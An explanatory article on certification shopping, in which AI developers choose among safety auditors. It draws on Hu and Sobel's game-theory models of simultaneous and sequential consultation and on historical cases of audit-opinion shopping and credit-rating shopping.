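# Certification shopping: consulting AI safety auditors one at a time or all at once

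## What is certification shopping?

Certification shopping is the practice of choosing among auditors, or trying several, to obtain a favourable certificate. It can happen wherever a company needs outside approval and has some say in who gives it. Financial regulators have complained about it for at least four decades, first in company accounts and later in credit ratings. The same problem now arises in AI, because governments have begun to rely on private bodies to check whether AI systems are safe.

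Suppose a company has built an AI system and may release it once any one of three outside auditors judges it safe enough. All three run the same tests and estimate a 3 per cent chance of a serious accident in the first year. The first auditor accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent, the second up to 2 per cent, and the third up to 5 per cent. The first two would refuse approval, but the company can still release the system if it finds the third. The company deceives nobody, and each auditor applies its own standard honestly.

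The *developer* is the company that wants to release the system; economists call it the manager, the sender or the applicant. An *auditor* is an outside body that examines the system and may approve its release (an "expert" or "certifier" in the economic models). A *certificate* is an auditor's statement that the system meets a safety standard, and the release itself, a legal benefit or public trust must depend on it. The *approval rule* sets how many approvals a release needs, whether one, a majority or all. In the invented case, the same three opinions allow the release under a one-approval rule but block it under either of the others. *Release scope* is how much an approval permits, from no release to full release. For example, an auditor might accept a release to a few hundred vetted customers but refuse a general one.

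A developer can approach its auditors in two ways. In *simultaneous consultation*, all auditors decide without seeing one another's decisions, even if they decide on different days. In *sequential consultation*, the developer asks one auditor after another and may stop once it has what it wants. For the three auditors above, the choice between the two doesn't change the outcome. The lenient one approves whenever it is asked, though in an unlucky order the developer first gets two refusals and pays some fees. Order matters when an auditor's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, or on what it learns from their decisions. Hu and Sobel (2022) compare the two arrangements in *Getting Permission*, and one of their illustrations is a teenager who needs permission from only one parent to stay out late. A parent who expects the other to say yes has little to gain by refusing.

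### Three ways in which choice helps the developer

In the invented case, the developer is searching for a lower standard. The auditors disagree about how much risk is acceptable, each holds to its view, and the developer looks for the most permissive one. Better tests would not help, because nobody has made a measurement error.

Repeated testing can help a developer even when every auditor holds the same standard. Suppose a system is unsafe and each examination has a 10 per cent chance of missing the fault. A developer that must accept one auditor's verdict then has a 10 per cent chance of a *false pass*, meaning approval of an unsafe system. If it may go to three auditors and needs only one approval, it fails only when all three catch the fault, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent. Its chance of a false pass is therefore 27.1 per cent, and with ten auditors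 it is 65 per cent. If three auditors must all approve, the chance drops to 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that the auditors err independently. Auditors who run the same tests will tend to miss the same faults, so a second or third attempt then helps the developer much less.

The developer's freedom to leave can also lead auditors to lower their standards to win or keep clients, which is called *catering*. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied it in the ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are pools of debt that banks cut into slices of differing risk. They quote Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director at the rating agency Moody's, who told the US inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two top ratings he wanted. Gary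 Witt, also formerly of Moody's, described underwriters who used the threat of dropping an agency as leverage. Such a threat can work even if the client never leaves, so a record of which auditors a developer hired could show no sign of it.

Catering and the search among fixed standards are hard to separate in practice. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not entirely distinct, since agencies feel pressure to cater because issuers can shop. But the two explanations predict different default rates. If agencies hold to their standards, a security with top ratings from two of them has met both standards and should default less often than a security with one top rating. If agencies cater, the second rating adds no such assurance. In the pre-crisis market, securities with two top ratings defaulted more often than those with one, which counts against shopping as the only explanation.

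The distinction between shopping and catering also matters for remedies, because a rule may weaken one and not the other. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined 12,469 slices of European asset-backed securities issued between 1998 and 2018, a period in which the EU began to require at least two published ratings for such products. Before the reforms, investors suspected catering and demanded extra yield when all agencies agreed on a rating. Afterwards they no longer demanded it, but signs of shopping persisted. This is evidence of what investors believed, which may differ from what agencies did, and the study leaves open how much of the change came from the rules and how much from the crisis.

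### From opinion shopping to AI audits

American accountants and their regulators were already speaking of "opinion shopping" by the mid-1980s. Aulana Peters, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told accountants in May 1985 that the agency saw the practice increasing. Her speech (Peters 1985, *The Accounting Profession*) describes a case similar to the invented one above. Broadview Financial, a savings and loan holding company, had counted as revenue a $4 million fee from a sale of undeveloped land, but the fee was paid out of money that Broadview itself had lent for the purchase. When its auditors learned this, they told the company that it should restate its accounts. Broadview resisted, took the question to four other firms among the "Big Eight" that then dominated the profession, and ended its search at one willing to accept its treatment of the fee.

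In another case Peters described, two savings institutions changed auditors after a dispute over an accounting treatment. The new auditors never asked why their predecessors had disagreed with the client, although professional standards required them to. One auditor's refusal protects nobody if the next auditor does not know about it or chooses not to ask.

Companies filed 678 reports of a change of auditor in fiscal 1984, but she granted that many had switched for better services or lower fees. Historically, only a few such reports had involved a disagreement over accounting, so the number of switches is a poor measure of how much shopping goes on. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* quotes the definition the SEC settled on in 1988: "the search for an auditor willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that serves the company's reporting aims, even if that makes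 its reporting less reliable.

In credit markets, a slightly different form of the practice was called "rating shopping". A company that shops for an accounting opinion typically replaces its auditor, which leaves a trace. A bond issuer could instead collect preliminary ratings from several agencies and publish the best. Griffin and colleagues explain that before the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, an underwriter that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden.

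AI developers are now acquiring similar choices. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them under the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House, and under a pilot scheme in Connecticut. In one of the EU AI Act's assessment procedures, the provider "may choose any of the notified bodies", which are outside assessors, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) already want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from "shopping for favorable auditors".

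### The game theory behind the models

Economists study these situations as games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. The examples below all use a one-approval rule with three scopes: no release, a limited release and a full release. The developer takes the widest scope that any auditor approves.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two auditors both like a limited release best and a full release least, but both approve a full release. Neither can narrow the scope by backing down, because the other's approval still stands, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both approving a limited release, which they prefer, is also a Nash equilibrium, and we can't predict which of the two will occur from the concept alone.

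To choose between equilibria, Hu and Sobel rule out strategies that a sensible player would avoid. One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it never does worse, whatever the others do, and does better in at least one case. For either of these two auditors, approving a limited release weakly dominates approving a full one, because the result is the same if the other auditor approves a full release and better if not. Removing the dominated strategy also removes the unwelcome equilibrium.

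*Repeated deletion* continues this process, because removing some strategies may make others dominated in the smaller game that remains. Suppose we keep one of the two auditors, A, which prefers no release to a full one, and replace the other with B. B likes no release best but considers a limited release the worst outcome, because a system open to only a few customers escapes public scrutiny. After the first round, A's only surviving strategy is to approve a limited release, while B can still refuse or approve a full release. B now knows that refusing will lead to a limited release, so refusal is deleted in the second round and B approves a full release, which is neither auditor's favourite outcome. With weak dominance, the order of deletion can affect which strategies survive. Hu and Sobel prevent this from affecting the outcome by assuming that no auditor is indifferent between two scopes.

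When players move in turn, the standard method is *backward induction*, in which we work out what the last player would do in each situation it might face, then step back to the player before it. Suppose the developer asks A first and B second. If A approves a limited release, B will approve a full one, because a limited release is the outcome B likes least. If A refuses, B refuses too. A prefers no release to a full one, so it refuses and the developer gets nothing. If the developer asks B first, it gets a full release, because B foresees that its own refusal would lead A to approve a limited one. B's preferences are unusual, and I would not build policy on them, but the example shows that order can decide the result even when nobody's opinion changes.

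The last tool is *updating a probability on evidence*. Suppose that one in five systems is unsafe, that an audit passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones, and that each developer asks one auditor. Out of 1,000 systems, 720 safe and 20 unsafe ones pass, so a certified system has a 20 in 740 chance of being unsafe, or 2.7 per cent. If developers may instead try up to three independent auditors and show only the approval, about 799 safe and 54 unsafe systems get a certificate, and the chance that a certified system is unsafe rises to 6.4 per cent. The certificate looks the same in both cases, so a reader who does not know how many auditors the developer tried cannot tell which figure to use.

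Most of the economic models that use these tools are built from the applicant's point of view. Hu and Sobel ask how the manager should organise consultation "to maximize his payoff", and they rank procedures by how good a project he ends up with. They find, for example, that an additional expert cannot harm the manager. In AI audits, this means that under a one-approval rule another auditor never narrows the predicted release and sometimes widens it, which benefits the developer but may harm everyone else. A reader concerned with public safety must therefore often reverse such rankings. This does not always work, since the public also loses when auditors keep a safe and useful system off the market, and Hu and Sobel do not assume that the experts' preferences match the public's.

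## What happens when a developer asks all auditors at once?

Hu and Sobel predict a single release scope for any given group of auditors. If each auditor has a favourite scope and likes other scopes less the further they are from it, the developer gets the most permissive auditor's favourite. If preferences don't follow this pattern, the developer can get a wider release. In one of their examples, it gets a full release although both auditors would prefer no release.

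### The rules of the game

A release can take one of several scopes, which Hu and Sobel call projects. The set of scopes, X, is finite, and its members form a line from smallest to largest. Most of the examples below use five:

- 0: no release
- 1: release to a few hundred vetted customers
- 2: release to any business that signs a contract
- 3: release to the general public, with limits on use
- 4: full release

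The developer always prefers a larger scope. It asks each of the I auditors for the largest scope that auditor will support, and auditor i names xᵢ. An auditor that names 2 also permits every smaller scope. When all have answered, the developer chooses the largest scope named, M = max{x₁, …, x_I}. If three auditors name 1, 0 and 3, the developer releases at scope 3. The developer doesn't need to know the auditors' preferences, because it asks them all the same question.

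Let uᵢ(x) be a number that is higher the more auditor i likes a release of scope x. Only the order of these numbers matters, and no auditor is indifferent between two scopes. Auditor i's payoff is uᵢ(M), so it depends only on the final scope, M. This is a strong assumption because it means an auditor doesn't care whose approval made the release possible, gains nothing by pleasing the developer, and takes no blame for having signed. Its preferences over scopes can otherwise be anything.

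### Why full release is always an equilibrium

When a developer asks two or more auditors at once, full release is always a Nash equilibrium, even if every auditor ranks it last. If they all approve full release, none of them can narrow the scope by changing its answer alone, as in the introduction's example with two auditors. This argument fails with a single auditor, which can simply name its favourite scope.

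The same reasoning applies to every other scope. An auditor can always widen the release by naming a larger scope, but it cannot narrow a release that another auditor supports. A scope is therefore an equilibrium outcome exactly when no auditor prefers any larger scope.

Auditors therefore rank the equilibria in the same way, even if they disagree about almost everything else. Suppose scopes 2 and 4 are both equilibria, and one auditor prefers 4 to 2. Whenever the outcome was going to be 2, that auditor could name 4 and get it instead, so 2 would not be an equilibrium. Every auditor must then prefer the smaller of any two equilibrium scopes, while the developer prefers the larger. Full release is the best equilibrium for the developer and the worst for every auditor.

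A developer would like to count on that equilibrium. Hu and Sobel (2019) call it "silly" in the slides for a talk, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, since it requires auditors to support a scope they all dislike merely because their own support makes no difference.

### The refined outcome

To choose between the equilibria, Hu and Sobel repeatedly delete weakly dominated strategies. Only one outcome remains, the refined outcome:

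π* = min{π ∈ X : uᵢ(π) ≥ uᵢ(x) for all x > π and all i}

π stands for a candidate scope and x for any larger scope. The colon means "such that", and the condition after it is the equilibrium test from above, which requires every auditor i to like the candidate at least as much as any larger scope. The "min" picks the smallest candidate that passes. We can find π* by hand by starting at no release and checking whether any auditor would prefer a larger scope. If one would, we move up a step and check again. The search always ends, because no scope is larger than full release.

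Hu and Sobel's Proposition 1 states that once no more weakly dominated strategies can be deleted, the largest scope that any auditor names is π*. Sobel (2019), *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, proves this in two parts.

One half of the argument shows that every answer above π* is eliminated, starting with the lowest. Let z be the smallest answer above π* that any auditor still has available, and suppose an auditor with that option is choosing between z and π*. If another auditor names z or more, both choices lead to the same release. If nobody else does, all the other answers are at π* or below, so this auditor's choice decides whether the release is z or π*. By the definition of π*, it prefers π*. Naming z is never better and sometimes worse, which eliminates z, and the same argument then applies to the next answer up.

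The other half shows that no outcome below π* can survive. If the smallest outcome still possible lies below π*, at least one auditor must prefer some larger scope. That auditor does at least as well by naming its favourite larger scope as by giving its present answer in every remaining case, and does strictly better in the case that would have produced the small outcome. Its present answer is therefore eliminated too.

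### Auditors with a single favourite scope

Preferences are *single-peaked* when an auditor has one favourite scope and likes the others less and less as they move away from it in either direction. An auditor with a fixed limit on risk could easily have such preferences. The three auditors from the introduction accept accident risks of up to 1, 2 and 5 per cent. Suppose the first-year risk is 0.5 per cent at scope 1, 1.5 per cent at scope 2, 3 per cent at scope 3 and 6 per cent at scope 4. If each auditor welcomes wider access up to its limit and increasingly objects beyond it, their favourites are scopes 1, 2 and 3.

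Each auditor does best to name its favourite scope, whatever the others do. Naming a larger scope may lead to a release it likes less. Naming a smaller one cannot restrain another auditor and may leave the release smaller than it wants. The developer therefore gets scope 3. The formula gives the same result. Scopes 0, 1 and 2 fail the test because the lenient auditor prefers 3, and scope 3 passes because all three auditors prefer it to 4.

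The most permissive auditor alone determines the scope of release. The other two could lower their limits to zero or leave the market, and the developer would still release at scope 3. This is the simplest form of the search among fixed standards, and having all three auditors answer at once does not prevent it. The prediction requires only one round of deletion, and no auditor needs to know what the others want.

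### An example in which both auditors lose

Hu and Sobel, in their *Online Appendix* (2022), construct a case with five scopes and two auditors whose preferences are not single-peaked. From best to worst, the rankings are:

- Auditor 1: 1, 3, 0, 2, 4
- Auditor 2: 0, 2, 1, 4, 3

Auditor 1 likes scope 1 best but prefers scope 3 to scope 2. Hu and Sobel place no restriction on preferences, so they allow rankings like this. They point out that larger projects may divide the gains differently, so that one expert's share rises and falls as the total grows. A safety auditor has a less obvious reason to rank releases this way, but it might if it thought a half-open release was more dangerous than a public one.

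The table applies the equilibrium test to each scope.

| Scope | Larger scopes that auditor 1 prefers | Larger scopes that auditor 2 prefers | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 3 | none | no |
| 1 | none | 2 | no |
| 2 | 3 | none | no |
| 3 | none | 4 | no |
| 4 | none exist | none exist | yes |

So π* is 4, a full release. Auditor 1 ranks it last and auditor 2 ranks it second to last, and they would both rather have no release, scope 1 or scope 2. Full release is also the only Nash equilibrium outcome, so the prediction doesn't depend on deleting dominated strategies. But going through the deletion shows how the two auditors end up there.

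1. In the first round, auditor 1 discards 0, 2 and 4 and keeps 1 and 3. Auditor 2 discards 1 and 3. It keeps 0 and 2, and also 4, because full release would at least save it from scope 3, which it likes least.
2. Auditor 2 now knows that auditor 1 will name at least 1, so no release is out of reach. It prefers scope 2 to scope 1, which makes naming 2 better than naming 0, and it discards 0.
3. Auditor 1 now expects auditor 2 to name 2 or 4. If auditor 2 names 4, auditor 1's answer is irrelevant. If auditor 2 names 2, auditor 1 can raise the result to 3, which it prefers. It therefore discards 1 and will name 3.
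4. Auditor 2 now faces a certain release at scope 3 unless it names 4, so it names 4.

The auditor whose favourite outcome is no release ends up approving full release. Both auditors would be better off if both named 0, but auditor 1 would then want to name 1, and the sequence would start again. In this game an auditor can only add permission, and it cannot commit to refusing if the other refuses. If the developer asks the same two auditors once each in turn, it gets far less permission, as the next section shows.

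### What is another auditor worth?

Adding an auditor never narrows the predicted release, because it only adds conditions to the test, so any scope that failed before still fails. The new auditor widens the release exactly when it prefers some larger scope to the current π*. Otherwise, the developer gains nothing by consulting it.

If all auditors have single-peaked preferences, every auditor except the most permissive is redundant. The developer whose three auditors have risk limits of 1, 2 and 5 per cent could add ten more with limits of 4 per cent and still get scope 3. Adding one auditor that accepted a risk of 6 per cent, and preferred wider access up to that point, would get it full release. Hu and Sobel show that, for preferences of any shape, an auditor is redundant if another auditor prefers the larger of two scopes whenever the first auditor does.

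However, strict auditors are not always redundant. In the five-scope example, auditor 1 alone would approve scope 1, and auditor 2 alone would approve nothing. Yet adding auditor 2 to auditor 1 expands the release from scope 1 to scope 4. We can't predict the effect of an extra auditor from the auditors' favourites alone. We would also have to know what the extra auditor would accept to avoid something worse.

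The value of extra auditors depends on which equilibrium one expects. If the developer could count on the equilibrium in which everyone supports full release, a second auditor would get it everything it wanted and a third would add nothing. Under the refined outcome, a third or a tenth auditor may still matter. For a regulator that accredits auditors under a one-approval rule, having many auditors is therefore harmless in itself if their preferences are single-peaked, but each new accreditation may admit an auditor more permissive than all the rest.

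### Asking only for a yes or a no

In the game so far, each auditor can name any scope. The developer can sometimes do better by restricting which scopes they can name. Hu and Sobel show this with three scopes: no release, a limited release and a full release. All auditors like the limited release best, and exactly one prefers a full release to no release. When the auditors can name any scope, the developer gets the limited release.

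Suppose the developer instead asks each auditor only whether it will approve a full release. The auditor that prefers full release to none now says yes, since a refusal would leave the system off the market. One approval is enough, so the developer gets its favourite outcome, even though every auditor, including the one that said yes, would have preferred a limited release.

The trick depends on that one auditor. If all the auditors ranked no release above full release, all would refuse, and the developer would lose the limited release it could have had. A developer that knows the auditors' preferences will therefore restrict the question only when doing so helps it. Hu and Sobel don't allow such restrictions in their main model. They report that a companion paper, *Getting Permission When Options Are Partially Ordered*, allows them and shows that the manager benefits from being able to limit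 the experts' options.

This effect can occur without anyone intending it. A pass/fail certificate limits auditors to the same choice that the developer offered in the example. Auditors who would have favoured a limited release may then approve too much or refuse too much, depending on how they rank the two extremes.

### What the model leaves out

The game includes no fact about whether the system is safe. The function uᵢ describes what an auditor wants, and the auditors run no tests and hold no private information. They can therefore disagree, but none can be mistaken or issue a false pass. A later section takes up fallible auditors. An earlier working paper, *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2019), names this as a direction for further work, since experts in its model cannot learn from one another, whereas real auditors could learn a good deal from a colleague's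 refusal.

The model also leaves out fees: the developer pays nothing to consult an auditor, and auditors earn nothing by approving. Hu and Sobel say the model could include payments between the parties if they were part of a project's description. But such payments would depend on which scope the developer releases, not on who approved it. A fee paid only to the auditor that approves would break the assumption that auditors care only about the final scope. The model therefore covers the search among fixed standards but not catering.

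The model also does not measure public harm, so the full release in the five-scope example is bad for the two auditors but not necessarily for the public. Hu and Sobel assume that one approval is enough, so their results do not carry over to rules that require approval from a majority or all of the auditors.

A less obvious restriction is that the scopes must form a single line. Real releases can vary in several respects at once, such as who may use a system and whether it has internet access. Hu and Sobel's working paper includes an example with two dimensions, which we can put in these terms. Both auditors like no release best. Auditor 1 ranks a public release without internet access second, a public release with it third, and internet access for a few vetted users last. Auditor 2's ranking is the same except that the second and last options are swapped. The developer may combine approvals,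 so if one auditor permits public use and the other permits internet access, it can offer the public a system with internet access.

Deletion now stops early, leaving auditor 1 to approve either nothing or public use, and auditor 2 either nothing or internet access. If auditor 1 expects auditor 2 to allow internet access, it prefers to allow public use as well. Likewise, if auditor 2 expects auditor 1 to allow public use, it prefers to allow internet access. The developer may therefore get a full release even though both auditors would prefer no release. It may also get nothing, because both auditors approving nothing is an equilibrium as well, so the model no longer gives a single prediction for releases of this kind.

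### How much reasoning does the prediction require?

In the working paper, Hu and Sobel concede that repeatedly deleting dominated strategies demands a lot of the players' rationality and is delicate. They defend it by comparing an auditor to a voter, who should think about the case in which their vote decides the election, since their vote makes no difference in any other case. An auditor's answer likewise matters only when everyone else names something smaller, so the auditor should choose for that case. This is a good argument for deleting strategies once, which is all that single-peaked preferences require. But reaching full release in the five-scope example takes four rounds of deletion, and in each round an auditor relies on the other having completed the round before.

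In experiments, people rarely reason that far. In *Implementation by iterative dominance and backward induction*, Katok, Sefton and Yavaş (2002) tested a procedure in which players should reach a particular outcome by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. When the players moved simultaneously, they typically avoided dominated strategies but completed only a limited number of rounds of deletion. Sefton and Yavaş had reached the same conclusion in an earlier experiment. In his lecture slides *Dominance-Solvable Games*, Wang (2025) summarises such experiments: nearly everyone manages one step and the median is two, though he wonders whether that figure is oversimplified.

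If the auditors in the five-scope example stopped after two rounds of deletion, auditor 1 might name 1 or 3 and auditor 2 might name 2 or 4. The release could then be anything from scope 2 to scope 4. Professional auditors might well get further, since the experiments used other games and laboratory subjects have less time and less at stake. But asking all the auditors at once gives them little help. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, show that a suitable version of a game in which players take turns contains a guide to carrying out the deletion, which the simultaneous form lacks.

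The auditors also need to know one another's preferences. Auditor 2 approves a full release only because it expects auditor 1 to name scope 3. If it wrongly believed that auditor 1 would stop at scope 1, it would name scope 2, and the release would be smaller than the model predicts. Competing AI auditors may know roughly who is strict and who is lenient, but they probably don't know each other's full rankings.

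Deletion may also fail to predict a single outcome when an auditor is indifferent. The slides for another talk, Hu and Sobel (2018), *Sequential versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, contain an example with only two options, which we can read as no release and full release. One auditor wants no release and the other doesn't care. Deletion rules out approval by the first auditor but leaves both choices open to the second, so either outcome remains possible. An auditor that is indifferent to safety would presumably approve for even a small fee.

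Small rewards can matter even when auditors do care about the release. Suppose two auditors each value a limited release 10 points more than a full one, and each gains 1 point of goodwill from the developer if it names full release. An auditor that expects the other to name the limited release will do the same, because 10 points outweigh 1. But if it expects the other to name full release, it will also name full release, because naming the limited one would lose the point of goodwill without narrowing the release. Neither answer dominates the other, so the equilibrium that Hu and Sobel call silly survives. Their case against it holds only if an auditor gains nothing by approving what another auditor would have approved anyway.

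## What happens when it asks them one at a time?

A developer that asks auditors one at a time never gets a wider release than it would by asking them all at once, if the scopes form a single line from narrowest to widest and no auditor is indifferent between two of them. It can get a much narrower one. To do equally well, the developer must be able to go back to auditors that have already refused, and the auditors must believe its promise to stop asking.

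With single-peaked preferences, none of this matters. Suppose three auditors favour scopes 1, 2 and 3. If the lenient one comes first, it approves scope 3 and the others cannot reduce it. If it comes last, it raises the approved scope to 3. The developer gets scope 3 in every order, as long as it consults the lenient auditor. Hu and Sobel note informally in their slides that a sequential procedure brings neither loss nor gain in this case. Problems arise with auditors such as the two in the five-scope example, who would sometimes skip a middling scope to reach a larger one.

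### One visit to each auditor

Auditor 1 ranks the scopes 1, 3, 0, 2, 4 from best to worst, and auditor 2 ranks them 0, 2, 1, 4, 3. When the developer asks both at once, they end up approving scope 4, a full release. Hu and Sobel work out what the developer gets if it instead visits the auditors one at a time, each at most once.

If it visits only one auditor, that auditor picks the outcome it prefers, which is scope 1 for auditor 1 and no release for auditor 2. If it visits both, backward induction starts with the auditor that answers last, which sees what the other has approved and can leave that unchanged or raise it.

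| Scope the first auditor approves | Release if auditor 2 answers last | Release if auditor 1 answers last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the developer visits auditor 1 and then auditor 2. Auditor 1 would like scope 1, but if it approves 1, auditor 2 will raise the release to 2, which auditor 1 likes less than no release at all. Approving 3 is no better, because auditor 2 ranks 3 last and would raise the release to 4. Auditor 1 can therefore bring about only 0, 2 or 4. It likes 0 best of these, so it approves nothing, and auditor 2 approves nothing either.

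If auditor 2 goes first instead, it can bring about a release at scope 1, 3 or 4. It can't keep the system off the market, because auditor 1 will approve scope 1 anyway. Auditor 2 prefers scope 1 of these three, so it approves 0 or 1, and the system is released at scope 1.

A second auditor can therefore hurt the developer. Auditor 1 would have approved scope 1 on its own, but it approves nothing when auditor 2 comes next. When all auditors answer at once, an extra one never narrows the release. Hu and Sobel cite a related finding by the economists Li and Norman that an additional expert may harm the decision-maker if that expert must take a particular place in the sequence.

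Extra visits alone don't help the developer either. Suppose it announces a fixed schedule, such as 1, 2, 1, 2, and always completes it. However long the schedule is, the developer releases at scope 1 if auditor 1 goes last and releases nothing if auditor 2 does. Each auditor knows that the other will get another chance to raise the release, so neither will risk approving a middling scope early.

### Returning with a lower demand

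The *repeated-rounds protocol*, which Hu and Sobel call the canonical protocol, adds a stopping rule to the repeat visits. In the first round, the developer asks each auditor in turn for a full release and stops as soon as one agrees. If all refuse, it asks each of them again for the next scope down. With five scopes and two auditors, it asks at most ten questions. An auditor that refuses the current demand may still approve something smaller, and that approval stands, but the developer keeps asking until one meets the current demand.

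Hu and Sobel think this describes fairly accurately how people ask for permission in practice. The developer only needs to know its own preferences, not the auditors'.

To see what the two auditors will do, we again start at the end.

| Demand | Auditor that agrees | Release if that auditor refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the developer's demand ever falls to scope 1, auditor 1 agrees, because scope 1 is its favourite. Auditor 2 knows this and prefers scope 2 to scope 1, so it agrees when the developer asks it for scope 2. One round earlier, the developer asks auditor 1 for scope 3. Auditor 1 knows that refusing would lead to scope 2, which it dislikes more than scope 3, so it agrees too. In the first round, then, auditor 2 knows that if it refuses a full release, auditor 1 will approve scope 3. Auditor 2 ranks scope 3 last, so it approves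 the full release.

Each auditor gives way because it expects the other to agree to something it likes even less. Both would rather have no release than a full one, but neither can prevent a release alone. The same four steps lead to scope 4 when the auditors answer simultaneously.

The developer never makes the repeat visits. It asks auditor 1 for a full release, and auditor 1 may say yes or no, since auditor 2 will say yes anyway. The consultation ends after at most two questions. Anyone who read the developer's records would find an approval and at most one visit to each auditor, with no sign that the prospect of further visits had produced the approval.

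The protocol also works fairly well when auditors don't think four steps ahead. If auditor 2 doesn't look far enough ahead and refuses the full release, the developer asks for scope 3 next. Auditor 1 then has fewer steps to think through than auditor 2 had. The mistake may set the developer back a step or two, but the reasoning gets easier as the developer asks for less.

### Why the protocol reaches π* and nothing goes beyond it

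The result in the example holds in general. The repeated-rounds protocol always ends at π*, the refined outcome of the simultaneous game (Hu and Sobel, Proposition 2), and no other sequential protocol ends at a larger scope (Proposition 3).

To prove the lower bound, suppose the consultation ended at some scope π smaller than π*. Before the developer lowered its demand to π, every auditor must have refused the next scope up. But π* is the smallest scope from which no auditor would prefer to move to a larger one, so at least one auditor prefers some larger scope to π. When asked for the next scope up, that auditor could have named the larger scope, which would have met the demand and ended the consultation with a release it liked better than π. An auditor that thinks ahead would have done this, so the consultation can't end at π.

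The upper bound applies to every schedule, whatever the developer promises about stopping. Suppose an auditor approves exactly π* and nobody has approved more. Every auditor prefers π* to anything larger, so the last auditor consulted will add nothing. The one before it knows this and adds nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier auditor, so the consultation ends at π*. If the first auditor expected it to end at a larger scope, that auditor would do better by approving π* instead.

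The second proof depends on the auditor being free to name π*. If the developer can restrict the auditor to approving either a full release or nothing, the auditor loses this defence, and the developer can sometimes get more than π*. The repeated-rounds protocol avoids this problem even if every demand is a yes-or-no question, because the demands go through all the scopes in turn and an auditor can wait for the one it wants.

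Hu and Sobel consider only protocols in which the developer makes a finite number of visits and doesn't choose its next step at random. They report that randomness would not help the developer in their model, but they don't know whether an endless consultation could.

If both arrangements lead to the same scope, the choice between them may depend on practical differences. Hu and Sobel note in their slides that asking everyone at once requires no promise, while asking one at a time may require only one auditor to do any work, because the possibility of calling in the others can be enough. This saves considerable money or time when each audit is expensive or takes weeks. The model doesn't include the expense or delay of audits, but Hu and Sobel expect in their earlier working paper that adding them would favour sequential procedures.

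### The promise to stop

To guarantee itself π*, the developer must be able to choose which auditor to ask next, return to an auditor it has already asked, and commit to stopping once an auditor has met its demand. The last requirement is the least obvious, since it seems odd that a developer would gain by giving up the chance to ask for more.

Hu and Sobel show why with three scopes and two auditors who have the same preferences as A and B in the introduction. A likes a limited release best, then no release, then a full one. B likes no release best, then a full release, then a limited one. The developer uses the repeated-rounds protocol and asks A before B in each round.

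If the auditors believe that the developer will stop, A will approve a limited release in the second round. B foresees this in the first round. Because B most wants to avoid a limited release, it approves a full one, and the developer gets everything it wants.

Suppose the developer can't bind itself. If A approves a limited release in the second round, the developer will go on to B, which will raise it to a full release, so A refuses, as it did in the introduction. B also refuses the limited release because it knows that the next round will leave the system off the market. B therefore has no reason to approve a full release in the first round. The developer doesn't get even a limited release, which A would gladly have approved if the developer weren't ready to ask for more.

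A promise to stop is valuable even without repeat visits. In the five-scope example, the developer could promise auditor 1, which it visits first, to leave auditor 2 out if auditor 1 approves scope 3 or more. Auditor 1 can then approve scope 3 knowing that auditor 2 won't raise it to 4. It prefers 3 to the other possible outcomes, which are still 0, 2 and 4. The developer therefore gets scope 3 from a single visit, but would get nothing without the promise. Hu and Sobel find the same for a nearly identical pair of rankings in the working paper, where scope 3 is also the most that any single pass can achieve. To take the last step, to a full release, the developer must be able to make repeat visits.

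Under the working paper's protocol, which differs from the published paper's, the developer works out beforehand which auditor would raise the release from each scope to the next, then visits only those auditors, in reverse order. This avoids pointless questions, but the developer must know the auditors' preferences in detail. The repeated-rounds protocol, which Hu and Sobel credit to a suggestion by Christopher Turansick, removes that requirement, but the developer must commit to a longer procedure.

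This assumes that a developer can make such a promise. Hu and Sobel think it is realistic that a manager can break off a consultation, but not that he can insist on approval of a particular project. They compare a protocol to *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American handbook that sets out who may speak at a meeting and when. They acknowledge that they have no formal result to support the assumption, because the manager isn't a player in their game. A developer has a motive to break its promise, since it always prefers a larger scope, so an auditor might reasonably want the promise in a contract.

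### Would a single pass make releases safer?

In Hu and Sobel's five-scope example, the developer gets a full release from these two auditors because of the prospect of repeat visits and the promise to stop. It wouldn't get one in a single pass. Hu and Sobel don't discuss safety rules, but their example suggests that a regulator could prevent a full release it considered too dangerous by letting each auditor decide only once (a later section looks at legal bans on repeat applications).

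A ban on second visits works only if the developer must also ask the auditors one after another. If it may ask both at once, it gets scope 4 without visiting anyone twice. A developer that can promise to leave auditor 2 out still gets scope 3 from a single pass, and a one-approval rule makes this promise easy to keep because the developer needs only one signature. So even in the example that suits the ban best, it may only prevent the step from scope 3 to scope 4.

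With A and B, the same ban on visiting an auditor twice can help the developer. The developer can go to B first and get a full release, as in the introduction, but only because it can't go back to B afterwards. If it could, A would refuse the limited release, B would have nothing to fear from refusing the full one, and the system would stay off the market. The developer's own promise not to go back would not have the same effect as the ban.

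The two examples support opposite conclusions, and they differ only in how the auditors rank scopes that may never be proposed to them. A regulator is unlikely to know these rankings. The ban changes nothing if auditors have single-peaked preferences, which seem more natural for someone with a fixed limit on risk. The model therefore gives little support for a general rule for or against repeat visits, but somewhat more for the narrower claim that the number of visits is a poor measure of how much pressure a developer has put on its auditors.

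### When the developer can combine approvals

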